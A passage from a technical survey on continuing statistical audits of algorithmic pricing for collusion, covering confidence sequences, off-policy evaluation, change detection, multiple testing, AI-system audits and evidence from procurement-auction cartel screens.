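The regulator could instead use the reduction in rounds to set a lower target. With a target of 0.0095 and an exploration probability of 0.01, the settings that would catch the seller with private information, the published margin requires about 156 billion rounds. The refined continuing audit requires about 365 million, which would take more than 11 years at one round per second but about four days at a thousand per second. In large online markets, the regulator might therefore be able to detect collusion that seemed to require far too many rounds.

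### When lower variance saves little

Variance limits do not always shorten a test this much. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) examines how many hands of poker it takes to decide which of two AI agents is stronger. The data are 71,439 pairs of raw and corrected results from 15 configurations of language-model agents. Correcting for the luck of the cards reduced the variance of the results by a median factor of 54.

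This correction cut the number of hands needed by a median factor of 74 with a confidence sequence that is valid only approximately, and only in large samples, but by a factor of just 1.37 with one that is valid at every sample size. The second kind requires a limit on how much a player can win or lose in a hand, and that limit keeps the interval wide for many hands even when the variance is low. If results lie between $-B$ and $B$, the half-width is at least $4B\ln(2/\alpha)/t$ after $t$ hands.

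This problem affects the pricing audit much less because the audit uses far more data. With a largest error of 21, the same floor would keep the total margin above 0.025 for only about the first 130,000 rounds, and an audit that needs 2 million rounds runs well past that point. The floor matters more if exploration is very low, because the largest error then grows in proportion to $1/\pi$.

Approximate confidence sequences are narrower than exact ones and need no bound on the errors. Those in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* also adjust to the variance of the data. But their stated error rate holds only in the limit, as the first look comes later and later, so a seller facing a fine could reasonably ask how close its own log is to that limit. Li and colleagues use the approximate sequence as their main interval and the exact one as a conservative certificate.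 A regulator could similarly use the approximate method to decide whom to investigate and the exact one to decide whom to punish.

They also suggest publishing everything needed to recompute the interval at the moment of stopping, including the results, the stopping rule and the settings. This seems just as useful for pricing, because a regulator that could choose $\rho$ after seeing a seller's data could choose the value that produced the verdict it wanted.

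A regulator that names a last possible date can get narrower intervals. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) develops intervals that are valid from a first look at $m$ observations until the sample has grown by a chosen factor $\Delta$. One version extends Pocock's correction for clinical trials to continuous monitoring, using the same number of standard errors at every look. That number is the usual 1.96 when $\Delta=1$, since there is only one look, and a standard approximation gives about 2.8 when $\Delta=10$. The number keeps rising with $\Delta$, in line with the law of the iterated logarithm.

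This would suit a pricing licence that expires after ten years, but it still requires an end date. The guarantee is also approximate, so it has the same weakness as the other large-sample methods when a verdict leads to punishment.

### Evaluating prices the seller did not choose

The audit estimates how much a seller would have earned under a pricing rule it did not use. Machine learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, such as the offers a website shows its visitors, and off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done. A rule like "turn every 0.66 into 0.60" can be seen as a new policy for the seller.

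Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, solve this problem with bets. Each observation has an importance weight $w$, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 (not the regulator's target). To test whether the new policy's average reward is $v$, a sceptic updates her wealth in each round by the factor

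$$1+\lambda_1(w-1)+\lambda_2(wr-v).$$

The sceptic picks both stakes using only past data. The second bet is on the reward itself. The first doesn't directly involve the reward, but it helps because $w$ averages 1. If the old policy chose some action more often than its probability implied, the sceptic can see this in the weights and correct for the luck. The pricing regulator could use the same correction, since the log shows how often each price came up and how often it was expected to.

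The method can be used for gated deployment, in which a company keeps its old policy and replaces it only when the data reject the hypothesis that the old one is better. The company can check the data continuously without increasing the risk of a mistaken switch. However, the proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the importance weights have a known limit. When competing sellers learn from each other's prices, the observations are not independent and their distribution changes over time.

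*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) drops most of these requirements. The policy that collects the data may change as it learns, the average being estimated may change from round to round, and the weights need no common limit. In the paper's example, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000, so most weights are 5 and the largest is 1,000. The width of the paper's intervals depends on the variance in the data, so a few extreme weights do not determine it.

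They do not allow fully adversarial environments, because today's rewards could then depend on yesterday's actions. The new policy would have led to a different history, and the old data cannot show what rewards it would have earned there. The intervals still cover the average reward in each round given the history that occurred. That is enough for the pricing audit, because calibrated regret also takes the history as given and measures only what a different price would have earned in each round. For the same reason, the regulator cannot use either method to learn what the market would have looked like if the seller had competed from the start.

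Both groups also use predictions to reduce the variance. For pricing, the regulator could use earlier rounds to predict sales at every price, then apply the importance weights only to the difference between actual and predicted sales. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are bad. If they are always within 0.1 of the actual quantity, the variance falls by a factor of about 100. This could work well when each round covers hundreds of buyers. It helps much less when each round has only one buyer, because that person either buys or doesn't, and even the best prediction is often far off. The regulator also can't assume in advance that its predictions are good, so it would have to base its margin on a variance estimated from the data.

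None of these methods can evaluate an action that the old policy never takes. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore exclude algorithms that choose each action deterministically from past data, just as the original pricing audit fails sellers that do not explore.

### Continuing audits of AI systems

Researchers have already used testing by betting to audit other kinds of algorithms. In their 2023 fairness audits, Chugg and colleagues ask whether a model gives two groups the same average prediction. In each round, the auditor sees one prediction for a member of each group, $\hat Y^0$ and $\hat Y^1$, and multiplies her wealth by

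$$1+\lambda_t(\hat Y^0-\hat Y^1).$$

If the averages are equal, she can expect no profit. An online learning algorithm sets the stake $\lambda_t$ from past predictions and never risks more than half of her wealth. If the averages differ by a constant amount, her wealth grows exponentially and the test is certain to detect the difference eventually.

They tried the method on credit-default, census and insurance data, including cases where a company retrains its model during the audit. They also extended it to test the hypothesis that the averages differ by no more than a small tolerance. This version is closer to a pricing audit, in which the regulator accepts regret up to $r$ instead of requiring zero.

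The fairness test can only reject, so an auditor who has not rejected may have a fair model or too little data. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for a system to pass. The auditor looks for failure modes, which are groups of inputs on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold $q$. The groups must make up at least a minimum share of all inputs, which is 5 percent in the paper's experiments. The auditor may choose each test case after seeing the earlier results.

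The auditor runs two tests side by side. If the first test rejects the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode, the system fails. If the second rejects the hypothesis that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of $m$ cases, the system passes. If neither test rejects its hypothesis, the audit is inconclusive.

The simplest version uses Wald's likelihood ratio. With an accuracy threshold of 0.83 and an alternative of 0.73, a correct answer multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.73/0.83 = 0.88, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.27/0.17 = 1.59. If the auditor keeps testing a group with 58 percent accuracy, the evidence reaches 20 after about 25 cases on average. More flexible versions estimate the failure rate as they go and allow for a period in which the auditor is still searching.

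In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used science questions to test simulated systems with chemistry failures of different sizes, running each method 100 times. In another, they audited a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. Human annotations covered 28 categories in 81 notes. The system agreed with these annotations 88 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories.

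The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the version that estimated the failure rate and allowed for a search period detected failures most often. An auditor that was told in advance where the simulated system failed could reach a verdict after 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a failure mode when the simulated system had none, but auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed flawed systems. These passes were correct in a narrow sense, because their sampling plans would not have found the failure, but someone could easily mistake them for proof that the system was reliable.

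The pricing regulator has less control over its evidence than these auditors do, because the seller's algorithm sets the prices and the regulator cannot choose which one to examine next. But a seller that meets the minimum exploration probability cannot hide any of its price levels from the regulator, whereas an AI auditor may never examine the right group of inputs.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that no test of their second hypothesis can usefully pass a system before case $m$. Before then, any valid test has at most a probability of α of passing a system, even one that should pass. The hypothesis concerns what the auditor will find later, so an early pass would have to rule out discoveries that the auditor has not yet had a chance to make. The auditor therefore has to set a budget in advance.

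The continuing pricing audit avoids this limit because it tests only the seller's average regret up to the current round, and the log already contains evidence about that. The audit can therefore pass a seller at any time, without a preset number of rounds, but a pass is not a prediction about the next round.

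## Collusion that begins after a long clean record

The continuing audit tests a seller's average regret from the first round to the current one. That is a poor measure of recent conduct. Suppose a seller competes for $N$ rounds with no regret and then colludes, with a regret of $\rho$ in every round. After $M$ rounds of collusion its average regret is $M\rho/(N+M)$, which exceeds a threshold $h$ only when

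$$M>\frac{hN}{\rho-h}.$$

If $\rho=0.012$ and $h=0.006$, a seller that has been competing can then collude for just as long before its average reaches the threshold. Better estimates would not shorten this delay, because the true average is also below the threshold during that time.

The audit is also slow to detect flagrant collusion that follows a long clean record. In the five-price example, with a target of 0.05 and one round per second, a seller whose regret is 0.12 from the start fails the refined audit within about 12 days. If the same seller competes for ten years before colluding, its average regret takes another 7.1 years to exceed 0.05, the lowest level at which the seller can properly fail. The average takes 50 years of collusion to exceed 0.10, the level at which the audit is guaranteed to fail the seller.

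### Phases of doubling length

A seller can also keep its average regret from converging by alternating between competition and collusion in phases that double in length. It competes for one round, colludes for two, competes for four, colludes for eight, and so on. About two thirds of all rounds so far are collusive at the end of each collusive phase, and about one third at the end of each competitive phase, so its average regret keeps swinging between about $\rho/3$ and $2\rho/3$.

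Hartline and colleagues rule out false passes in the long run with a lemma that assumes the seller's plausible regret approaches a positive limit, so the lemma does not cover this seller. Their proof can be extended to this case because large underestimates eventually stop, so the estimate plus the margin keeps returning to about $2\rho/3$ or more and cannot tend to zero. But this long-run result does not determine what verdict a regulator with a fixed target should give today.

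With $\rho=0.12$, the average swings between 0.04 and 0.08. It never reaches 0.10, so the guarantee of failure never applies. Once the margin is small, every estimate between 0.05 and 0.10 meets the conditions for both passing and failing, so the verdict depends on the regulator's rule for such cases. If that rule favours passing, the seller passes from then on. If it favours failing, the seller wrongly passes during the first seventh of each collusive phase and wrongly fails during the first 60 percent of each competitive one. Both periods of error get longer with every cycle.

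### Why clean rounds dilute misconduct but rarely cancel it

Calibrated regret at least prevents a seller from building up negative regret that would offset later collusion. It adds up the gains from replacing each price, and none of these gains can be negative. If the seller competes at 0.50 and later colludes at 0.66, the years at 0.50 lower the average gain from replacing 0.66 only by adding rounds to the average.

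When regret is measured against the best single price, a seller can build up credit in competitive rounds that offsets later collusion. In the earlier two-seller market, with the rival's price at 0.66, suppose Seller 1 first uses its private information competitively, charging low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else about 0.52. It earns 0.197 per round, 0.020 more than the best single price would. It then ignores its information and charges everyone the collusive price of 0.60, which earns 0.171 per round, 0.006 less than the best single price would. Each competitive round therefore offsets more than three collusive ones, and the seller's regret stays negative until the credit runs out. Its calibrated regret, by contrast, is 0.006 times the share of collusive rounds.

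Gains and losses from switching prices can still cancel when the seller uses the same price in both periods. Suppose 0.66 was the right price for a year of high demand, when switching to 0.52 would have lost 0.01 per round. Demand then falls, and the switch would now gain 0.01 per round. If the seller stays at 0.66 for another year, the gain and the loss cancel, and its calibrated regret over the two years is zero.

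A seller can fail a test of recent rounds without colluding. Exponential weights, as Hartline defines it, chooses among prices according to their total profit since the start. If a price of 0.66 earns 0.01 more per round than 0.52 for a year, and the advantage then reverses, the algorithm takes about another year to prefer 0.52. A regulator that looks only at recent rounds will fail this seller, even though the seller satisfies the published standard. Testing recent conduct therefore requires sellers to adapt when the market changes, which the published standard does not.

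### Rolling windows and discounting

The simplest way to test recent conduct is a rolling window, which covers only the last $W$ rounds. After a clean record of any length, collusion raises the window's average above $h$ within $hW/\rho$ rounds. With the refinements from the previous section, a window of 2 million rounds, or about 23 days, has a margin of roughly 0.025. Collusion that produces a regret of 0.12 then fails the test within about 19 days, provided the estimation errors stay within the margin.

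The window length $W$ is hard to choose. A short window has a large margin, so it misses mild collusion, while a long one reacts slowly to severe collusion. The best length depends on how much the seller's conduct changes, which the regulator does not know in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe the same difficulty in classical change-detection methods.

Discounting avoids a sharp cut-off. The regulator multiplies the weight of every past round by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 each time a new round arrives, which gives the audit a memory of about $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. After a long clean record, the discounted average exceeds $h$ after about

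$$H\ln\frac{\rho}{\rho-h}$$

rounds of collusion. For a fair comparison, the two methods should have the same margin, which requires a window of $W=2H$. If $h$ is half of $\rho$, the window then takes $H$ rounds and discounting only $0.69H$. When $h$ is more than about 80 percent of $\rho$, the window is faster.

Under both methods, a seller that stops colluding has a clean window $W$ rounds later, so the regulator must keep a record of past failures if it wants them to have consequences.

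### Regret over every interval

A regulator could avoid choosing a window by requiring low regret over every interval. Learning theorists have studied this standard for regret against the best single action. *Strongly adaptive regret* is the highest total regret over any interval of a given length $\tau$, and a strongly adaptive algorithm keeps it close to the lowest achievable for that length. The regret allowed has to depend on $\tau$. *Online Learning* (2019) points out that a single bound for all lengths must be at least of order $\sqrt T$, which permits any behaviour on intervals shorter than that.

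In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) showed how to achieve this standard when the learner sees what every action would have earned. They run copies of an ordinary learning algorithm on intervals of different lengths and shift weight towards the copies that have recently done well.

They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee it when the learner sees only the result of its own action, as most sellers do. Suppose one price has always been better than another. A seller with low total regret rarely tries the worse price, so there are long stretches in which it probably never does. If the worse price becomes the better one during such a stretch, the seller doesn't notice. More precisely, if total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $K$, there is an interval of at least $T/(4K)$ rounds on which expected regret may be proportional to the interval's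 length. The result also applies to calibrated regret, which is never smaller than regret against the best single price.

This obstacle is small for a pricing audit because the regulator already forces sellers to explore. In the earlier five-price example, random prices cost a competitive seller about 0.017 per round, so its total regret grows in proportion to $T$, and the interval in the theorem is only about 15 rounds long. A seller that explores at a constant rate can estimate what every price would have earned and use those estimates in a strongly adaptive algorithm.

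A second observation in each round also helps. With two queries per round, the learner in *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{n\tau}$, up to logarithmic factors, on every interval of length $\tau$, where $n$ is the number of actions. An online shop could do something similar by showing different prices to two groups of visitors at the same time, but the published audit would have to allow two prices in one round.

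The regulator can detect collusion without testing every interval separately. Daniely and colleagues divide the rounds into consecutive blocks of length 1, and do the same separately for lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a billion rounds, only 30 blocks are in progress at once. Any run of $L$ collusive rounds contains a complete block of at least $L/4$ rounds, so the regulator will test at least one block made up entirely of collusive rounds. Severe collusion can be detected in a short block, so the regulator finds it sooner than mild collusion, which takes a longer block to detect.

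### Detecting the change itself

Sequential change detection checks at every round whether the data have recently started to behave differently. The betting example from the previous section shows why an ordinary sequential test is slow to detect a change that comes late. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets a fifth of her wealth on heads at every toss. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, she typically has about a billionth of a dollar left. If the coin then starts to land heads 60 percent of the time, she needs about 1,010 tosses to get back to one dollar and about another 150 to reach 20 dollars.

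CUSUM, a method that Page introduced in 1954, gives her a new dollar whenever she has less than one. If $L_n$ is the factor by which her bet multiplies her wealth in round $n$, her wealth becomes

$$M_n=L_n\max\{M_{n-1},1\}.$$

The clean record no longer holds her back, and she reaches 20 dollars about 150 tosses after the change. In the related Shiryaev–Roberts method, a new bettor joins with one dollar in every round, and $M_n$ is the wealth of the whole group:

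$$M_n=L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1).$$

Reaching 20 dollars is weaker evidence than before because the bettors keep receiving new money. Statisticians usually measure the risk of false alarms by the *average run length*, the average number of rounds until a false alarm if no change ever happens. The *detection delay* is the number of rounds between a change and the alarm.

Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a record of evidence whose expected value, whenever the observer stops, is at most the expected number of rounds played. The Shiryaev–Roberts group satisfies this condition because it receives one dollar per round and cannot expect to profit before the change. If it sounds the alarm at $1/\alpha$ dollars, the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$. An alarm level of 1,000 dollars therefore gives an average run length of at least 1,000 tosses. A single bettor reaches that level about 340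 tosses after the coin changes.

This argument does not require independent data or a known distribution. Shin and colleagues apply the method to the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They treat an average of −1 or below as poor form and look for a rise above 1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the method detects an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) studies the same type of problem, where a bounded quantity has an average of at most $m$ before the change and above $m$ afterwards. It proves a lower bound on the detection delay and gives a detector that attains it when the average run length is large.

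A pricing regulator can use the estimated gain from replacing one price with another as the bounded quantity, and the target $r$ as the limit. The hypothesis is then that regret stays at or below $r$ on every interval, but even a good seller will violate this on very short intervals. The regulator can therefore allow a fixed total loss $B$ on any interval, on top of $r$ per round. This delays the alarm by roughly $2B/(\rho-r)$ rounds, or about 48 minutes in the five-price example with $B=100$.

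Some detectors look for any change and need no limit such as $r$. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) constructs one for data whose distribution is unknown both before and after the change. In a simulation where the average of normally distributed data rose by one standard deviation after 500 observations, this detector needed about 17 more observations to detect the change, compared with 28 for a method based on repeated confidence sequences.

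Such a detector is a poor fit for a pricing audit because it would raise an alarm when a seller started to compete better or when Christmas shoppers arrived. Saha and Ramdas also prove that if the change comes very early, a detector with a strict limit on false alarms will probably never detect it, because it has too little data on the earlier behaviour. A test against a fixed limit on regret also catches a seller that colludes from its first day, and so never changes its behaviour.

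### The price of a lifetime guarantee

An average run length of a hundred years still means that false alarms will keep happening. The regulator may prefer to limit the probability that an innocent seller ever triggers one. Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, show what this costs. Suppose the probability of a false alarm over $T$ rounds may be at most $\alpha$, and that wherever the change occurs, the detector may miss a deadline of $d$ rounds with probability at most $\beta$. They prove that for large $T$, $d$ must be at least about

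$$\frac1C\left[\ln T+\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)\right],$$

where $C$ measures how easily one round of data distinguishes the two kinds of behaviour.

To see why, divide the $T$ rounds into $T/d$ blocks. The false-alarm probabilities of the blocks add up to at most $\alpha$, so some block has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha d/T$. If collusion starts at the beginning of that block, the detector must sound the alarm within the block with probability at least $1-\alpha-\beta$. But $d$ rounds of collusion can make an alarm only about $e^{Cd}$ times more likely than under competition. If $T$ grows and $d$ doesn't, this factor is eventually too small to reach the required probability.

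The same argument shows that if the regulator insists on a fixed deadline, every block must have a false-alarm probability of roughly $e^{-Cd}$ or more, so false alarms recur at a steady rate. For example, CUSUM with a constant threshold has a bounded delay, but the probability that it has given a false alarm tends to 1. Huang and Veeravalli assume independent observations and known distributions, and a regulator that knows less cannot expect to do better.

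The delay has to grow only if the detector must be ready for a change at any time. Saha and Ramdas prove one lower bound for a single date and another for all dates up to $T$, and only the second contains $\ln T$. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) had earlier found a gap of this logarithmic size between its upper and lower bounds. The difference between Saha and Ramdas's two bounds gives regulators a reason to make sellers report when they replace their pricing software. The regulator could reserve part of its permitted error probability for those dates and react faster when a change is most likely.

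Huang and Veeravalli also show that growth of this order is sufficient. They raise the CUSUM threshold over time, so that at round $t$ the evidence has to reach

$$\frac{\pi^2t^2}{6\alpha}.$$

This threshold is the reciprocal of the test level $6\alpha/(\pi^2t^2)$ from the earlier schedule. The probability of ever giving a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$. The logarithm of the threshold determines the delay and grows like $2\ln t$.

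The following table applies this to the five-price example at one round per second. After a clean record, the seller begins to collude, with a regret of 0.12 against a target of 0.05. The calculation covers all 25 pairs of prices. It assumes that the regulator knows the seller's cost, that the misconduct lies in a single price, which the seller posts with probability 0.8, and that the bets are set for a regret of 0.12.

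| Clean record | Average since the start exceeds 0.05 after | Detector with levels of order $t^{-2}$, total error 0.05 | Detector with average run length of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 2.4 days | 1.7 days |
| 1 year | 8.6 months | 2.7 days | 1.7 days |
| 10 years | 7.1 years | 3.0 days | 1.7 days |
| 100 years | 71 years | 3.4 days | 1.7 days |

Averaging over the whole log dilutes the evidence of collusion, so the detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the clean record. The shrinking test levels that provide the lifetime guarantee add only about seven hours each time the record becomes ten times longer. They therefore cause little of the delay, and a regulator can keep them if it stops averaging over the whole log.

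It can also choose levels that fall more slowly. Saha and Ramdas weight the detector that starts in round $s$ in proportion to $1/(s(1+\ln s)^2)$. These weights have a finite sum, and the delay grows like $\ln t$ instead of $2\ln t$. After ten clean years, that would reduce the delay in the example from 3.0 days to just over 2 days.

At these speeds, the lifetime guarantee seems worth having whenever an alarm leads to a penalty. It is harder to justify for mild collusion, because the delay is inversely proportional to the square of $\rho-r$. At a regret of 0.06, the delay after ten clean years is about five months, and the lifetime guarantee accounts for more than two of those months. In that case, a regulator could investigate at a constant threshold and punish only at the rising one.

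### Costs that drift over the years

The published test checks whether a single unit cost can explain all of a seller's prices. Over many years, an honest seller can fail this test because its cost changes. Suppose a seller would sell $1-p$ units at price $p$ and can charge 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. Its cost is zero for the first half of the log and 0.4 for the second, so it maximizes its profit by charging 0.5 and then 0.7. A regulator that assumes a constant cost finds that 0.2 fits the log as well as any other. At that cost, 0.6 would have been the best price throughout, so the seller appears to have a regret of 0.01. This exceeds the 0.0095 target that a regulator would need to catch the seller with private information.

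Short windows largely solve this problem. If the cost varies by at most $\Delta$ within a window, assuming a constant cost from that range changes calibrated regret by at most $\Delta$, so the regulator can add $\Delta$ to the margin. With 3 percent annual inflation, a cost of 0.30 rises by about 0.08 over the 7.7 years of the original five-price audit, but by only 0.0006 over 23 days.

If the regulator chooses a new plausible cost for every window, a seller that starts to collude can price as if its costs had just gone up. The regulator gives the seller the benefit of the doubt, so it may find a cost that justifies the new prices. Hartline and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of plausible costs through the rule of reason, the antitrust doctrine under which a court examines a practice in its market context. In a continuing audit, the regulator should also limit how fast the assumed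 cost can change. It could tie a petrol station's cost to the wholesale price of fuel and require invoices for anything beyond that.

Change detectors need the same limit. In some of Shin and colleagues' applications, the data may drift before the change, as long as they stay within the permitted class. If the regulator includes every plausible path of costs in that class, an ordinary cost increase will not cause more false alarms than the regulator has allowed for. But a wider class also covers more collusion.

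### Many sellers and many windows

A guarantee for one seller does not limit the number of false alarms across a market. If a regulator monitors 1,000 innocent sellers with an average run length of 100 years each, it can expect up to about ten false alarms a year. If it instead tests each seller once a month at a level of 0.05, it can expect up to 600 a year.

The strictest remedy is to limit the probability of even one false failure among all sellers, by dividing the permitted error of 0.05 by 1,000. This adds little delay because the delay depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. After ten clean years, it raises the delay in the table from 3.0 to 3.5 days.

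A less strict standard limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of failures that are false, counting the share as zero if no seller fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 sellers, most failures could be false. Limiting the false discovery rate to 0.05 would keep that share to at most one in twenty on average.

An audit without an end date needs an online version, which sets the level of each test before later results arrive. One such rule, which Xu and Ramdas call e-LOND, fits the betting approach well. The regulator chooses weights $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ that add up to at most 1. If $F$ sellers or windows have failed so far, it gives test $i$ the level

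$$\alpha_i=\alpha\,\gamma_i\,(F+1)$$

and declares a failure if the evidence $E_i$ is at least $1/\alpha_i$. A false failure at test $i$ adds at most $1/(F+1)$ to the final share of false failures, because there are then at least $F+1$ failures in total. It also requires $\alpha_iE_i\ge1$, so the amount it adds is at most $\alpha_iE_i/(F+1)=\alpha\gamma_iE_i$. For an innocent seller the expected value of $E_i$ is at most 1, and the sum over all tests is therefore at most $\alpha$. The proof works even if the tests depend on one another, as they will when rivals share customers or windows overlap.

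The levels rise with every failure, which makes the rule more powerful in markets with a lot of collusion but raises a question of fairness. After 20 members of a cartel have failed, the next seller faces a level 21 times as high as it otherwise would, even if it had nothing to do with them. A regulator that imposes fines would find that hard to defend in court. It also has little reason to try in large online markets, where protecting every innocent seller takes only half a day longer. The false discovery rate is more useful for deciding which sellers to investigate in smaller markets, where data are scarce and every reduction in the level adds months.

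## Whether repeated testing weakens cartels

Sellers who expect an audit can plan around it. Some economists have worried that audits can also help sellers collude, because the threat of failing a test may discourage cartel members from breaking their agreement.

### How a test can hold a cartel together

The threat of a price war usually deters cartel members from undercutting one another. If a price war would also make the members fail a regulator's test, the threat of a fine adds to the deterrent.

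*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this effect creates a cartel where there would otherwise be none. Suppose two firms with no costs bid for a contract in every period. The lower bid wins, and the buyer pays at most 1. Each firm values a payment next period at only 0.4 times the same payment today. If both always bid 1, each expects 0.5 per period, which is worth about 0.83 in total today. A firm that bids slightly less wins at once and earns almost 1, so it gains from undercutting even if it earns nothing in every later period. Competition therefore drives bids to zero.

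Now suppose a regulator announces that on a certain date it will fine both firms if the winning bid has ever jumped by more than 0.2. Such jumps are a common warning sign that a cartel has formed or collapsed. If one firm undercuts, the other responds by bidding zero, the winning bid jumps, and both pay the fine. If the fine is large enough, neither firm undercuts. They bid 1 in every period before the test except the last, when they bid 0.8. That drop is too small to count, so they pass.

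Firms discount future fines, so the further away the test is, the larger the fine needed to deter a firm from cheating on the cartel. Five periods before the test, the fine must be about 17 times the value of a contract, but one period before, 0.85 times is enough. In a continuing audit the next test is always close, so a badly designed test could help a cartel even if fines are modest.

Cyrenne (1999), in *On antitrust enforcement and the deterrence of collusive behaviour*, argued that fines can raise cartel prices. In that model, a price war always leads to detection. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, found this assumption odd, since a tiny drop below the cartel's trigger price exposes it while a large price change above the trigger does not. Harrington instead let the risk of detection depend on the size of price changes. The cartel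 then raises its price slowly, and in one simulation two firms take more than 30 periods to raise it from 33 to 45. Once the price has settled, continuing to collude attracts little attention, but cheating starts a price war that is easy to notice. Members therefore have more to lose by cheating than they would without antitrust law, so the cartel can eventually charge more.

This result holds only if the cartel could not have sustained the monopoly price without antitrust law and a price war is more likely than stable prices to attract attention. If the risk of detection is the same however prices move, antitrust law lowers cartel prices in every period.

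### Tests that a competitive firm can pass

Ortner and colleagues reply that a regulator can avoid the problem by choosing tests that competitive firms pass whatever their rivals do. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids maximises its expected profit from that auction, given what it knows and how the others behave. At date $T$, the regulator tests each firm on the last $M$ auctions. The tests are *asymptotically safe* if a firm that is competitive in those auctions passes with probability at least

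$$1-G(M),\qquad\text{where } G(M)\to0\text{ as }M\to\infty,$$

in every economic environment the regulator considers possible. The test for price jumps is not safe, because a competitive firm that bids against a cartel in a price war may fail it too.

The argument that safe tests do not help cartels has four steps:

1. Any member can leave the cartel and bid competitively from then on, including in all $M$ auctions that the regulator will examine.
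2. A firm that does so never expects to lose money, because it can decline to bid.
3. It passes with probability at least $1-G(M)$, even if all the others try to make it fail.
4. The regulator's fine, $K$, therefore adds at most $G(M)K$ to the punishment the others can threaten, and this amount vanishes if $G(M)$ falls faster than the fine grows.

Cheating is then almost as attractive as it would be without a regulator, so a scheme that would have collapsed without the test still collapses with it. Ortner and colleagues prove this for a sequence of games in which the test date moves further into the future and the examined period lengthens more slowly. They assume that the fine grows so that its value today stays constant, and that there are finitely many possible bids, costs and signals. They also note that the argument only needs every firm to have some way to pass with high probability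 without losing money, which is a weaker condition than full safety.

Safe tests can also hurt cartels. A firm fails one such test if it too often ties with or narrowly loses to the lowest rival bid. The test is safe if bidding is costly, because a competitive firm must have a profit margin that covers the cost of its bid, and it would give up a little of that margin to win more often.

Suppose preparing a bid costs each of two firms 0.05. Without a regulator, both can keep bidding 1 if they value next period's profit at least 0.526 times as much as today's. To pass the test, they have to keep their bids apart in many auctions, which pushes the winning bid below 1. Each firm then has less future profit to lose by cheating today, so today's price has to fall too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the firms are only just patient enough to collude, the cartel loses nearly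 all its profit.

### Evidence from procurement auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, the regulator sees every bid and can work out which contracts a firm would have won at other prices. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found that winning bids in Japanese auctions tend to have surprisingly few losing bids close to them. Suppose a firm wins 1,000 contracts of similar size. If it would have lost fewer than about 20 of them by raising all its bids by 2 percent, the increase would have earned it more money, whatever its costs. A competitive firm would not keep missing that profit, so a test for missing close bids is safe, meaning that competitive firms pass it.

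Ortner and colleagues suggest that cartels created these gaps to evade regulators, who often look for bids that are too close together. They examined about 400 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura from 2007 to 2009, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. Close bids were rare, as were winning bids just below the maximum price. The pattern fits their explanation but does not prove it, since cartels may leave gaps just to make sure the chosen firm wins.

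Other tests compare bidders who narrowly won with bidders who narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar under competition. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reports this comparison for school milk auctions in Ohio. Around Cincinnati, where dairies colluded in the 1980s by letting the current supplier win, more than 70 percent of narrow winners were current suppliers, compared with about 20 percent of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio, the shares were about 50 and 43 percent.

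They also describe Japanese auctions from 2003 to 2005 in which no bid met a secret maximum price and the firms had to bid again. The lowest bidder was lowest again more than 95 percent of the time, even when the first bids had almost tied, while the second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time. In a similar sample, according to a summary on Competition Policy International, about 1,000 firms bid in ways inconsistent with competition, and they won close to a fifth of all projects, worth about $8.6 billion.

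The best evidence on how firms react to a test comes from Kawai and Nakabayashi's (2024) *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*. They identified 240 Japanese construction firms whose bids looked collusive and sent a random subset a letter explaining the test and the firm's own result. The test checks whether losers asked systematically higher prices than winners in auctions where two firms almost tied on the overall score, which combines price and quality. In their 2023 draft, this price gap fell from 8.25 standard errors to 1.56 for the 106 firms that received letters, but barely changed for the other firms, from 5.80 to 5.66.

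The firms had apparently not stopped colluding. Winning bids did not fall significantly, and losers more often bid above the secret maximum price, where they had no chance of winning. The draft also reports that narrow winners still had less recent work than narrow losers, a sign that firms were taking turns. (A second test that the letter described showed no significant change.)

Kawai and Nakabayashi point out that a cartel could evade the test only by lowering the winning bid or letting its designated losers submit invalid bids, which are a known warning sign. Evading a regret audit should be harder, because if the regulator knows a seller's costs, the seller can lower its regret only by pricing closer to its best response.

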